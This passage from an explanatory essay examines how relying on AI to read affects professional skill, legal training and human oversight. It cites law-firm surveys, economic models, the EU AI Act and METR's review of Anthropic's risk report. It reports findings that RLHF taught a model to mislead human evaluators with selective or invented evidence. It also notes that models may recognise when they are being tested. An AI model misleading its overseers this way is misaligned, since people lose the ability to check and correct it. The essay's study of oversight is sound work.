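Scholars can accept claims from both sides without contradicting themselves. Culbertson herself grants that patterns in a large collection can be useful for interpretation. A historian might use AI to find twenty relevant letters among ten thousand and then read those twenty closely. The two approaches conflict when the historian cites the AI's description of the letters instead of reading them closely, or when a department has to decide whether its students should spend a term on one novel or on learning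 to search a thousand.

### When the author becomes the reader

In some fields, scholars now read ideas that AI produces. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of connections with the smallest total weight that links every point in a network. The algorithm is deterministic, meaning it makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had been looking for such an algorithm for decades. The three wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the AI's work.

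All three of those jobs depend on close reading. To verify a proof, a reader must check that each step follows from the earlier ones and doesn't rely on an unstated assumption. Simplifying a proof is harder, because the reader must know which parts of the argument are unnecessary. Proof-checking software can do some of the verification, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement it checks is the theorem people care about.

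The case shows that a scholar can delegate the discovery and still do demanding reading. It offers little evidence about whether that reading will preserve the scholar's other skills, since Khanna, Putterman and Song could draw on what they had learned from finding proofs themselves. Mathematics also suits this arrangement unusually well. A complete proof contains everything needed to check it, apart from the established results it uses, so a careful enough reader can find a missing step just by reading it. But a historian who has only an AI's account of ten thousand letters has to go back to the archive to find a letter the account left out.

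## How professions pass reading skill to beginners

People now entering a field may do much less of the work that prepared Khanna, Putterman and Song to check an AI's proof. A profession keeps a skill only if each generation teaches it to the next, so reading could decline across a profession even if no experienced reader got worse. Medical educators already discuss never-skilling as a risk for their trainees, according to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026).

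Law is a useful case to examine because lawyers learn much of their reading after law school, in paid work.

### Paid work that trains juniors

Junior lawyers have traditionally spent much of their time reading. Clients pay for the results, and the juniors learn from their supervisors' corrections.

| Task | What the junior practises | What a senior might correct |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Noticing an unusual clause among many ordinary ones | An exception the junior passed over |
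| Case research | Working out what a court decided and how later courts treated it | A judge's passing remark that the junior took for the ruling |
| Citation checking | Comparing a sentence in a brief with the page it cites | A case that supports a narrower claim than the brief makes |

In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that firms are reluctant to pay for training in general skills because a rival can hire people once they are trained. Junior work avoids this problem by letting people earn money for the firm while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. If AI does the review, the firm loses the income that paid for the training. Nik Guggenberger, a law professor, told Axios in *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) that juniors would then have "no real material anymore for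 them to train on".

The best evidence that contact with senior colleagues builds skill comes from software engineering. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites a study of engineers at a large American company that closed offices and then called employees back. Younger engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Nobody seems to have run a similar study of lawyers' reading.

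### What changes when AI reads first

Suppose a junior reads 300 leases a year and misses something important in one out of ten. A supervisor who checked them all would have 30 mistakes to correct. If an AI reads the leases first and the junior reads only the 60 it flags as unusual, the same error rate produces six mistakes. The flagged leases might be harder and teach more per lease, but the junior would still get much less practice.

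The remaining corrections may also teach juniors less. When a senior finds an exception missing from an AI's summary, the junior learns that the summary was wrong, but doesn't find out whether they would have noticed the exception themselves.

AI drafts need a lot of citation checking, so a firm that insisted on it might give juniors more practice at comparing a claim with its source than they used to get. The court filings described earlier show that some lawyers skip this work.

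Today's juniors will eventually supervise others, and those who never learned to spot a missing exception won't be able to correct a beginner who overlooks one. The next group would then have weaker teachers as well as less practice. Nobody can have observed this yet, because it would take years to happen and AI has been able to do the work for only a few. Legal Cheek's *Junior lawyer development at risk as AI takes over volume work* describes interviews with 16 senior leaders of large firms about how trainees built judgement through repeated document review and research. The leaders can only predict how the next generation will turn out from what they know of how their own learned.

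### Better work from weaker juniors

In *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, the lawyer Stevie Cline argues that AI moves juniors from building legal work to reviewing it. Reviewing well requires the expertise that building would have taught. An experienced lawyer may notice that a memo misdescribes a ruling because she once made that mistake and a senior corrected it. A junior who has only reviewed AI drafts has no such experience.

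Cline makes a similar argument about research. Lawyers who follow citations from case to case learn how the cases relate to one another, while a tool that returns three cases and a summary gives them the answer without that background. Being wrong, for instance losing a motion they expected to win, also teaches lawyers to judge how strong an argument is. Cline worries that AI's tidy, confident answers will give juniors less experience of uncertainty.

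Firms might not notice the loss because AI improves weak juniors' work the most. Cline's evidence is an earlier trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, in which GPT-4 improved the quality of the least skilled law students' work the most. If two juniors would score 4 and 7 out of 10 on memos written alone, but score 7 and 8 with AI, their supervisor sees a gap of one point instead of three and has little reason to spend extra time teaching the weaker one. Cline expects the problem to become apparent only when a weak junior has to work without AI or train someone else.

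This part of the argument is convincing, and a firm could test it by occasionally asking juniors to read and write without AI. But Cline offers no new data and goes too far in saying that a competent AI draft is "worse than no draft at all" for learning. The Minnesota law students who used AI first later did better work without it, although Shen and Tamkin's software engineers learned less with AI.

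Cline also cites *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, by Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, as evidence that unguided research is valuable. The paper argues nearly the opposite, that beginners learn more when someone guides them. If so, a good AI explanation could help a beginner who would otherwise struggle to follow the cases.

### What lawyers told LexisNexis

Many lawyers share Cline's concern. LexisNexis, which sells legal databases and AI tools, surveyed 873 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland in December 2025 and January 2026. In its report, *The mentorship gap*, 72% of respondents were concerned about juniors' legal reasoning and argumentation, and 69% about their ability to verify claims and check sources. Only 2% said that AI mainly strengthens learning. Among juniors, 51% worried that they might become too reliant on AI, compared with 45% of legal leaders.

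These are opinions, and LexisNexis didn't test anyone's reading. It also didn't compare today's juniors with those from before chatbots, whom seniors may have criticised just as much, or explain how it chose its respondents. The 2% figure sounds more damning than it is, because a lawyer who thinks AI helps learning in some ways and harms it in others would not say that it "mainly" strengthens learning, and the report leaves that word out of its headline figures.

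LexisNexis has a commercial interest in the results because concern about source-checking helps it sell its own AI product, whose answers link to legal sources. The report recommends treating AI as a "thinking partner" and promotes the product as a way to do so. Legal Cheek covered the survey under the headline *Research suggests AI is impacting junior lawyers' judgement*, but the survey did not measure that effect.

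### A model of who learns from whom

In Ide's economic model of a profession over several generations, people spend one period as juniors and the next as seniors. Each senior who takes on a project needs *N* units of routine work. Machines do *I* units and juniors do the other *N* − *I*, at one unit per junior. Each junior acquires exactly the skill of the senior they work for.

There are as many juniors as seniors, but each project needs more than one junior, so only the better seniors get juniors. Everyone in the next generation therefore learns from one of the better seniors, and average skill rises. In the long run, output grows by a factor of (*N* − *I*)^*θ* per generation, where *θ* is larger if the best seniors are much better than the rest.

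Now suppose machines take over a further amount of routine work, *Δ*. After *t* generations, output compared with what it would otherwise have been is:

(*m*/*h*)^*Δ* × (1 − *Δ*/(*N* − *I*))^−(1 − *θ*) × (1 − *Δ*/(*N* − *I*))^(*θt*)

The first term is the immediate gain from replacing juniors, whose productivity is *h*, with machines, whose productivity is *m*. The second is the further gain from freeing juniors from some projects, which lets more seniors take on projects of their own. The third is the loss from slower learning, which grows with each generation.

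Ide illustrates the model with *N* = 2.7, *I* = 1, *m* = 2, *h* = 1, *θ* = 0.5 and *Δ* = 0.5. Each active senior then trains 1.2 juniors instead of 1.7. Before the change, the top 59% of seniors (1 ÷ 1.7) trained everyone. Afterwards it takes the top 83% (1 ÷ 1.2), so some juniors learn from weaker seniors. The formula becomes 1.41 × 1.19 × 0.84^*t*:

| Generations after the change | Output compared with no further automation |
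|---|---|
| 0 | 168% |
| 1 | 141% |
| 2 | 119% |
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 5 | 70% |

Output still grows after the change, but by about 10% per generation instead of 30%, and by the third generation the initial gain is gone. If a generation lasts ten years, as Ide's discount rate suggests, losing the gain would take about thirty years. The table shows how the process works rather than how large the effect would be, because its inputs are not estimates for law firms or any other profession.

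The loss depends on assuming that a senior can handle only one project, however much routine work the machines do. In this example, if automation let the best seniors take on about 42% more projects, each would again train 1.7 juniors, and growth would not slow. Ide shows that this is less likely if supervising people remains the bottleneck. A partner whose AI reviews contracts quickly may still need just as long to go through a junior's reading of a judgment.

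In Ide's model, skill spreads more slowly only because fewer juniors work for the best seniors; no junior loses a job or gets too little practice. If Cline is right that juniors also learn less from each piece of work, the two losses would add up. But Ide also finds that automating tasks that teach nothing does not harm learning, so the effect of automating document review depends heavily on which parts juniors learn from.

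Ide cites evidence that junior employment has fallen by 9% at firms adopting generative AI, relative to other firms, while senior employment has not changed. Other studies he cites have mixed results, and none of this evidence shows which seniors the remaining juniors work for.

### When firms stop training and readers stop contributing

Garicano and Luis Rayo ask whether firms will still find it worthwhile to train juniors. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains their model with the example of a law firm. In the model, juniors can't afford to pay for training and can't reliably promise to pay later, so they work in exchange for it. AI makes their simplest work nearly worthless, but it also makes a fully trained associate more productive, which gives firms a reason to keep training people.

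*Training in the Age of AI*, a working paper, compares the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained person's output is more than *e* (about 2.72) times the novice's, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that ratio the guarantee disappears, and further advances in AI could end the career path.

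Suppose AI alone can do contract review worth $100 an hour, and a trained associate using AI can do $400 worth. The associate produces four times as much as AI alone, so training is safe. If AI improves until it produces $200 alone and the associate produces $500, the ratio falls from 4 to 2.5. The associate produces more than before, but training is less secure because AI's output alone has grown by a larger proportion. As in Ide's model, this result depends on juniors being unable to pay for their training. Loans, public subsidies or enforceable agreements to stay at a firm could keep training going at a lower ratio.

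Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider knowledge that a whole community shares. A lawyer who studies a line of cases for one client may also work out an argument that other lawyers later use. An AI that gives good advice on the client's problem leaves the lawyer less reason to study the cases, so the community gains less from the work. The model describes the stock of shared knowledge, *X*, with this equation:

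1/*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1/(*X*ₜ + *λE*ₜ) + *Σ*²

Here *E* is everyone's total effort, *λ* is how much shared knowledge each unit of effort adds, and *Σ*² is how quickly knowledge goes out of date. If effort falls too far, the community loses knowledge faster than it replaces it. Each person may still make better decisions at first, because the AI's advice more than makes up for their reduced effort.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, shared knowledge can collapse to zero only if people's effort responds very strongly to its rewards. A 1% fall in the benefit of a little more effort has to reduce effort by more than 4%, so a 10% fall would reduce it by more than a third. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured this response. It also questions the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the new algorithm for minimum spanning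 trees. However, Acemoglu and colleagues also examine a version in which AI produces some shared knowledge, and there some knowledge survives even if a collapse occurs.

The model is also less suited to apprenticeship than the other two. Robbins points out in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model's generations don't overlap, so it has no older people who teach younger ones. A profession with committed teachers might keep its knowledge even if most members read less. But teachers from a generation that never learned to read closely would have less to pass on.

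### The case for letting some of the work go

Some lawyers think juniors will benefit from losing the routine work. Emma Danks, a partner at Taylor Wessing, told LexisNexis that juniors will take on complex work much earlier, which will speed up their development if firms deliberately teach judgement. Alessandro Galtieri, a lawyer at Colt Technology Services, said that drafting is "often just drudgery". Juniors probably do learn much less from their three hundredth ordinary lease than from their third. But they may need some routine work before they are ready for harder work. In the patent trial described earlier, only the senior lawyers' unaided work improved.

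Firms could also separate training from client work. Simmons & Simmons' *Legal talent 2.0* (2026) compares lawyers with surgeons, who learn through active teaching and supervised practice rather than by repeating low-value supporting tasks. Because client work was never designed for teaching, a junior might learn more from twenty leases chosen for their hidden exceptions, with immediate feedback on each, than from months of reading whatever documents clients send.

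AI could supply some of that feedback, which would help if seniors became too few or too busy. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* describes a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more in less time than classmates taught through active learning. The tutor made its students do the reasoning themselves. The researchers tested students right after the lessons, so the trial doesn't show whether the benefit lasted.

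Someone has to pay for this kind of training, a problem that junior work used to solve. The law firm Simmons & Simmons suggests treating some training as an investment, like research and development, because firms may not recover its cost from clients. A firm that makes this investment risks losing its trainees to competitors that spend nothing on training.

A profession can also lose some skills without harm. Manz and Manz, who worry about AI, accept in *Use It or Lose It* (2026) that calculators have replaced long division and that few people can make shoes by hand. Few lawyers would now trace a case's later history through printed volumes, and their clients are no worse off. Finding relevant cases by hand may become another skill that lawyers can safely lose. But they need to be able to work out what a case decided so they can tell whether an AI has described it correctly. Manz and Manz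 endorse advice from the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton to avoid AI "when learning the subject is as important as the content being created".

### What law schools and firms have changed

The University of Chicago Law School has banned laptops and phones from first-year classes and moved to in-class exams, starting in autumn 2026, according to TechSpot's *UChicago Law bans laptops and phones for first-year students* (2026). In *Rethinking Legal Education in the AI Era* (2026), the school says that students must learn to think without relying on AI, but also that employers will expect them to use it. The school has added an AI module to first-year research and writing, and licensed AI tools for its students.

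Students at Chicago can still ask an AI to summarise a case the night before class. The new rules make this riskier, because a teacher may question them about the case when they have no screen, and they will eventually sit an exam in the classroom. This encourages students to read for themselves without the school having to monitor how they prepare.

Washington and Lee requires law students to take a one-credit course built around Harvey, a commercial legal AI product, before they read their first case (Speck, 2026, *Washington & Lee Requires AI Training Before 1L Classes Begin*). Columbia Law School allows AI to support learning but restricts its use for written work and original legal analysis, according to Law360's *New AI Policy At Columbia Law Permits Use Within Guardrails*.

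In *The training crisis*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins observe that people can learn to use AI well in weeks or months, while legal judgement takes years. On that view, students lose little by learning to use AI later, but could lose more by learning it first if they then seldom struggle through a case alone. Washington and Lee's course might still help them if it taught them to compare an AI's summary with the case itself.

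The law firm Ropes & Gray lets juniors spend 20% of their billable time studying AI, according to the Law Gazette. *Two Big Law firms unveil AI-specific training for first-year associates* (Karabin, 2025) reports that Ropes & Gray and Latham & Watkins are both giving up short-term revenue to train new associates in AI. So large firms will sometimes pay for training that clients don't pay for, though learning to use AI is different from learning to read a contract.

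Kennedys, an international law firm, has designed its programme more directly around the work juniors have lost. It announced a partnership with the AI company Spellbook to build skills that juniors used to gain from writing first drafts and reviewing documents. In the LexisNexis survey, 52% of respondents supported a simpler measure, exercises in which juniors check AI answers against authoritative sources. Firms could plant errors in those answers, as suggested earlier, especially by leaving out exceptions.

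None of these schools or firms has reported a measured effect on how well beginners read. Chicago's first students under the new rules haven't finished their first year, and comparing them with earlier classes would be difficult because students' use of AI is changing too. A large firm could run a better test by randomly assigning half its trainees to do the first reading themselves on one matter in five, then having every trainee read the same unfamiliar contract without AI a year later.

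## What human oversight of AI requires of readers

The law may still depend on close readers after a profession stops training them. Human oversight means that people monitor, question and can overrule an AI system, and much of that work is reading. A judge reads an AI's summary of the evidence, a benefits officer reads its recommendation on a claim, and a lawyer reads its draft.

A person overseeing an AI needs the skill to tell whether its output is right, enough attention to notice when it isn't, time to check it, and the authority to reject it. Oversight can fail if any of these is missing. Suppose a benefits officer has to decide 60 claims in an eight-hour day, or one every eight minutes, each with an AI's recommendation. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, even an expert with full authority can only judge whether most recommendations look plausible.

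### What the rules expect of people

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include filtering job applications, assessing claims for public benefits, and helping judges research and interpret the facts and the law. A law firm's research tool is generally not considered high-risk.

The article names automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Developers must enable overseers to stay aware of this tendency, to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard or reverse it. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

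Knowing about automation bias may not help much. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues described earlier, teaching people about the bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice but no better at noticing what the system had missed. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the awareness rule falls on developers, although the work setting also causes the bias. A developer can put a warning on the benefits officer's screen but can't give the officer 20 minutes to spend on each claim.

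These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses mentioned above and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management, so developers still have no official standard for oversight. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only provided more time.

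Lawyers already have to check AI's work. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised that relying on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could violate a lawyer's duty of competence. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. Before filing anything in court, lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including the omission of a controlling authority.

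Courts also require people to check AI's work. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which long predates chatbots, lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. In *Ayinde* (2025), the English High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. California state courts that allow generative AI must have a policy requiring judges and staff to take reasonable steps to verify AI material, even if someone else prepared it for them. A similar federal rule would have covered the faulty orders from the offices of Judges Neals and Wingate.

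| What an overseer needs | EU AI Act | Rules for lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Organisations must choose competent, trained people | Lawyers must be competent, including in their use of AI |
| Attention | Developers must help overseers stay aware of automation bias | Lawyers face sanctions if they miss errors |
| Time | No minimum, though organisations must provide "necessary support" | No minimum, though lawyers may bill for time spent reviewing |
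| Authority | Overseers must be able to reject the output | Lawyers decide what they sign |

Both sets of rules are fairly clear about authority. Neither requires employers to test whether their reviewers catch errors.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms in government. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, because officials can promise that a person will catch its mistakes and then blame that person for any that are missed.

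Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan. The benefits officer's employer, for example, would have to test whether officers with eight minutes per claim notice bad recommendations.

Much of the research Green relied on concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. An overseer can't look up the answer, but a reader can check an AI's account of a contract against the contract itself. One might reasonably expect people to do better when they have the source.

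In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether an AI had correctly answered a question about a long passage. The researchers compared a model before and after training on human feedback, a common method that rewards a model for answers people approve of. The training did not make the model more accurate, but it raised the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers by about 24 percentage points. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with evidence it picked selectively from the passage or made up.

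The model was much weaker than current ones, and people with more time might have caught more errors. Still, the experiment suggests that having the source does little to protect readers who don't have time to read it. It also gives a reason why errors may become harder to spot as AI improves: training that rewards approval can reward persuasive mistakes.

Professional experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but even very experienced professionals can miss many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very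 experienced 46%.

Some studies have found less deference to machines. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported on three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, in which people treated an algorithm's advice much like identical advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, since they took part soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used to police childcare benefits. But the result is a reason not to blame AI for every unchecked recommendation, because people may also accept a colleague's recommendation without checking it.

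### How METR read a risk report

A recent case shows what overseers can achieve by reading carefully. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is 186 pages long. One section argues through eight main claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would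 detect a higher risk.

The reason the risk is low matters because capabilities change. If the models can't yet do much harm, the risk may rise with the next model, but it may not if it is low because the safeguards work. A reader who checked only whether the conclusion seemed plausible would have agreed with Anthropic and missed the disagreement about why the risk is low.

Readers need to pay attention to exact wording even in the report's headings. One main claim is that unknown misalignment of a severe and pervasive kind is "very unlikely". It is supported by four weaker claims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". The stronger claim may still be justified, because four independent findings that each halved the odds of misalignment would together cut them to a sixteenth. But if all four depended on one faulty assumption, they might be worth little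 more than a single finding. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several of the findings at once. Readers have to connect that limitation to the findings to know how far to trust the stronger claim.

Nobody seems to have tested what readers would learn from an AI summary of METR's review. A one-sentence summary might well have been, "An independent evaluator agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low." That is true, like the one-sentence summary of the lease, but it omits the part that someone deciding about the next model most needs, as well as the review's own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. A longer summary, or one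 that answered a question about METR's reasons, could have included all of this.

People also leave things out when they summarise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most news coverage of the risk report led with the misalignment rating, which Anthropic had raised from "very low" in February to "low". The article argues that the most serious disclosure came two sections later. For eleven months, filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' conversations.

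Good readers also need access to the evidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version, however carefully, could have come away with too favourable a view of that monitoring.

In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and independence includes owning no shares in the company. METR can now read more, but the public doesn't see all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential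 information that could speed up other developers. Everyone else therefore has to trust METR's reading of that evidence.

METR also disagreed with another part of the same report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI speeding up AI research was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

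METR can publish criticism but can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model, so it lacks the fourth thing an overseer needs. Its criticism can still have an effect. In May, METR (2026) found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

### If people lose the ability to check

Some researchers think delegating to AI will gradually remove the check that oversight depends on. Liu and colleagues describe their experiments as cognitive evidence for "gradual disempowerment". Jan Kulveit and colleagues used that term in 2025 for the possibility that people lose influence over economies, governments and culture bit by bit, as AI takes over their work in these areas, without a sudden seizure of power. Liu and colleagues suggest that sustained AI use could contribute to this by wearing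 away people's abilities and motivation. They compare the process to slowly heating water around a frog, because each act of delegation seems harmless.

In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, an interview with Gideon Nave and Shaw, Nave similarly worries that AI could surpass humans partly because humans get worse, though people usually imagine it happening because AI gets better. He compares the ability to check AI output to a muscle, which people may lose if they don't use it.

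The evidence covers only the first step of this argument. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the drop in persistence would build up or fade with daily use. The longer studies of doctors have had conflicting results on whether skill declines at all.

Losing skill is different from losing power. Kulveit and colleagues' main concern is that institutions would have less reason to serve people if AI supplied the work and cooperation that people now provide. That could happen even in a society full of excellent readers. A court would keep its legal authority even if its judges read less well than their predecessors. Skill matters more directly to whether people use their authority well, as the radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues illustrate.

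Another reply is that oversight needs some good readers, not a whole population of them. Three people wrote METR's review of the misalignment section, for example. Most people already rely on specialists to judge whether a bridge or a medicine is safe, and could do the same with AI. But specialists start as beginners, and the routine work that used to train them may disappear. People who don't read the evidence also have to decide which specialists to believe, and a summary that reports only the specialists' conclusion does little to help them decide.

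### Letting machines do the checking

Human checking is not very accurate in some kinds of work, so replacing it need not be a loss. In a 2011 study by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, software-assisted searches found 77% of the relevant documents on average, while manual searches by lawyers and other reviewers found 59%. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. When the AI was better alone, adding a person tended to lower performance. If that holds for an AI that reads contracts, a human reviewer could add errors as well as remove them.

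AI can also help people review text. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). People who saw AI-written criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws in it than people without that help. The AI didn't need to be right every time, because people could check each criticism and reject the bad ones.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. Two AI systems argued for opposing answers and could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had no help.

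A debate like this might have helped the tenant in the first section, because an AI arguing that the tenant could not leave in March would have had good reason to quote the exception for unpaid rent. But Khan and colleagues' questions each had one right answer, and one of the debaters always argued for it. The meaning of "unpaid" in the lease is open to interpretation. Two AIs could argue about whether it covers disputed rent, but the tenant would still have to decide what to risk.

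Several AI checkers may also miss the same things. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of hundreds of language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If one model overlooks an exception in a text, a second may overlook it too, and their agreement would give the reader false confidence. Anthropic's risk report includes a review in which Claude, the company's own AI, evaluates the misalignment assessment. Such a review may find real weaknesses, but it can't settle whether Claude is trustworthy, because that is what is being assessed.

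A formal proof offers stronger protection because it sets out every step of an argument in a language that a simple program can check, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, after patching bugs in some of them. Such work used to be very slow, and people needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

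As with proofs in mathematics, someone still has to judge whether the specification, the statement that the proof establishes, matches what people meant. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of names and writes the specification "the output is in alphabetical order". A function that deletes every name and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, so it could be proved correct even though it is useless. The specification also needs to require that the output contain the same names as the input.

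One result that Anthropic announced shows how much can depend on wording. Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover multithreaded programs, larger inputs, or other kinds of error. A reader told only that "AI has proved the library secure" would not know about these limits.

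Mistakes of this sort have occurred in verified software. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified systems and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from faulty specifications, from the verification tools, and from assumptions about other software the verified parts relied on. None were in the parts that had been proved correct.

Even so, formal proof greatly reduces what people have to read. A specification may fill one page while the program and its proof fill thousands. Someone has to read that page very carefully, but one expert could spend a whole day on it. Formal proof is less useful for contracts, poems and risk reports, because nobody can write a complete formal definition of a fair summary or a good interpretation.

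### Keeping people able to check

The remaining approach is to organise work so that people stay able to check AI output. Firms and public bodies could check a sample of that output against the sources, plant errors for reviewers to find, regularly have people work without AI, and test their skills. Some evidence supports each of these measures, though it comes mostly from tasks other than reading.

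Formal Opinion 512 supports checking a sample of an AI tool's work. In its example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large number of long contracts. The lawyer would not necessarily have to read every contract if they had already tested the tool on a smaller set, compared those summaries with the contracts and found them accurate.

Simple probability shows how large the smaller set needs to be. As before, let *e* be the share of summaries with an error and *d* the share of those errors that the reader catches. The chance of checking *n* randomly chosen summaries and finding nothing wrong is (1 − *de*)^*n*. Setting that to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

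| Summaries checked, with no error found | Highest plausible error rate if the reader catches every error | If the reader catches a third of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 29% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.0% |

If a lawyer checks 30 contracts and finds no mistakes, the tool could still be wrong about almost one contract in ten. Sampling can't replace skill, because a reader who notices only a third of the errors has to check about three times as many summaries to be equally sure of the tool, as the last column shows. But sampling does let an organisation use its best readers where they are most useful and give them enough time for each document.

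Planting errors can also counter people's tendency to miss things they rarely encounter. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In a 2007 follow-up, short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert later, when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

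A law firm could copy this with a weekly batch of summaries, half of which contain errors. The errors would need to resemble real ones, since practice at spotting invented cases may not help reviewers spot missing exceptions. Searching a picture is also much quicker than checking a contract, so the benefit may not carry over.

Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy (1996) provide evidence for including periods of unaided work. They used a flight simulation like the one described earlier. At first, all participants missed many of the automated system's failures. Partway through, some had to do the system's job themselves for ten minutes. After the automation returned, they caught significantly more of its failures than those who had never taken over. The experiment measured attention during a few short sessions, so it doesn't show that occasional practice preserves a skill for years.

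Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various kinds of automation switched off. Most of the pilots' skill at controlling the aircraft was intact, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these mental tasks. If readers are similar, a lawyer who works through a judgment alone once a month may benefit less than one who keeps questioning the AI's account every day.

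Tests of reviewers already exist in medicine. People who read mammograms for Britain's breast screening programme regularly assess sets of images with known diagnoses, under a scheme called PERFORMS. Yan Chen and colleagues (2023) used two of these sets to compare 552 readers with an AI. The AI detected 91% of the cancers and the readers 90% on average. An employer can use a test like this to find out which reviewers need help and whether people still add anything to the AI. But people may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested, so hiding test cases in ordinary work would better measure their usual attention.

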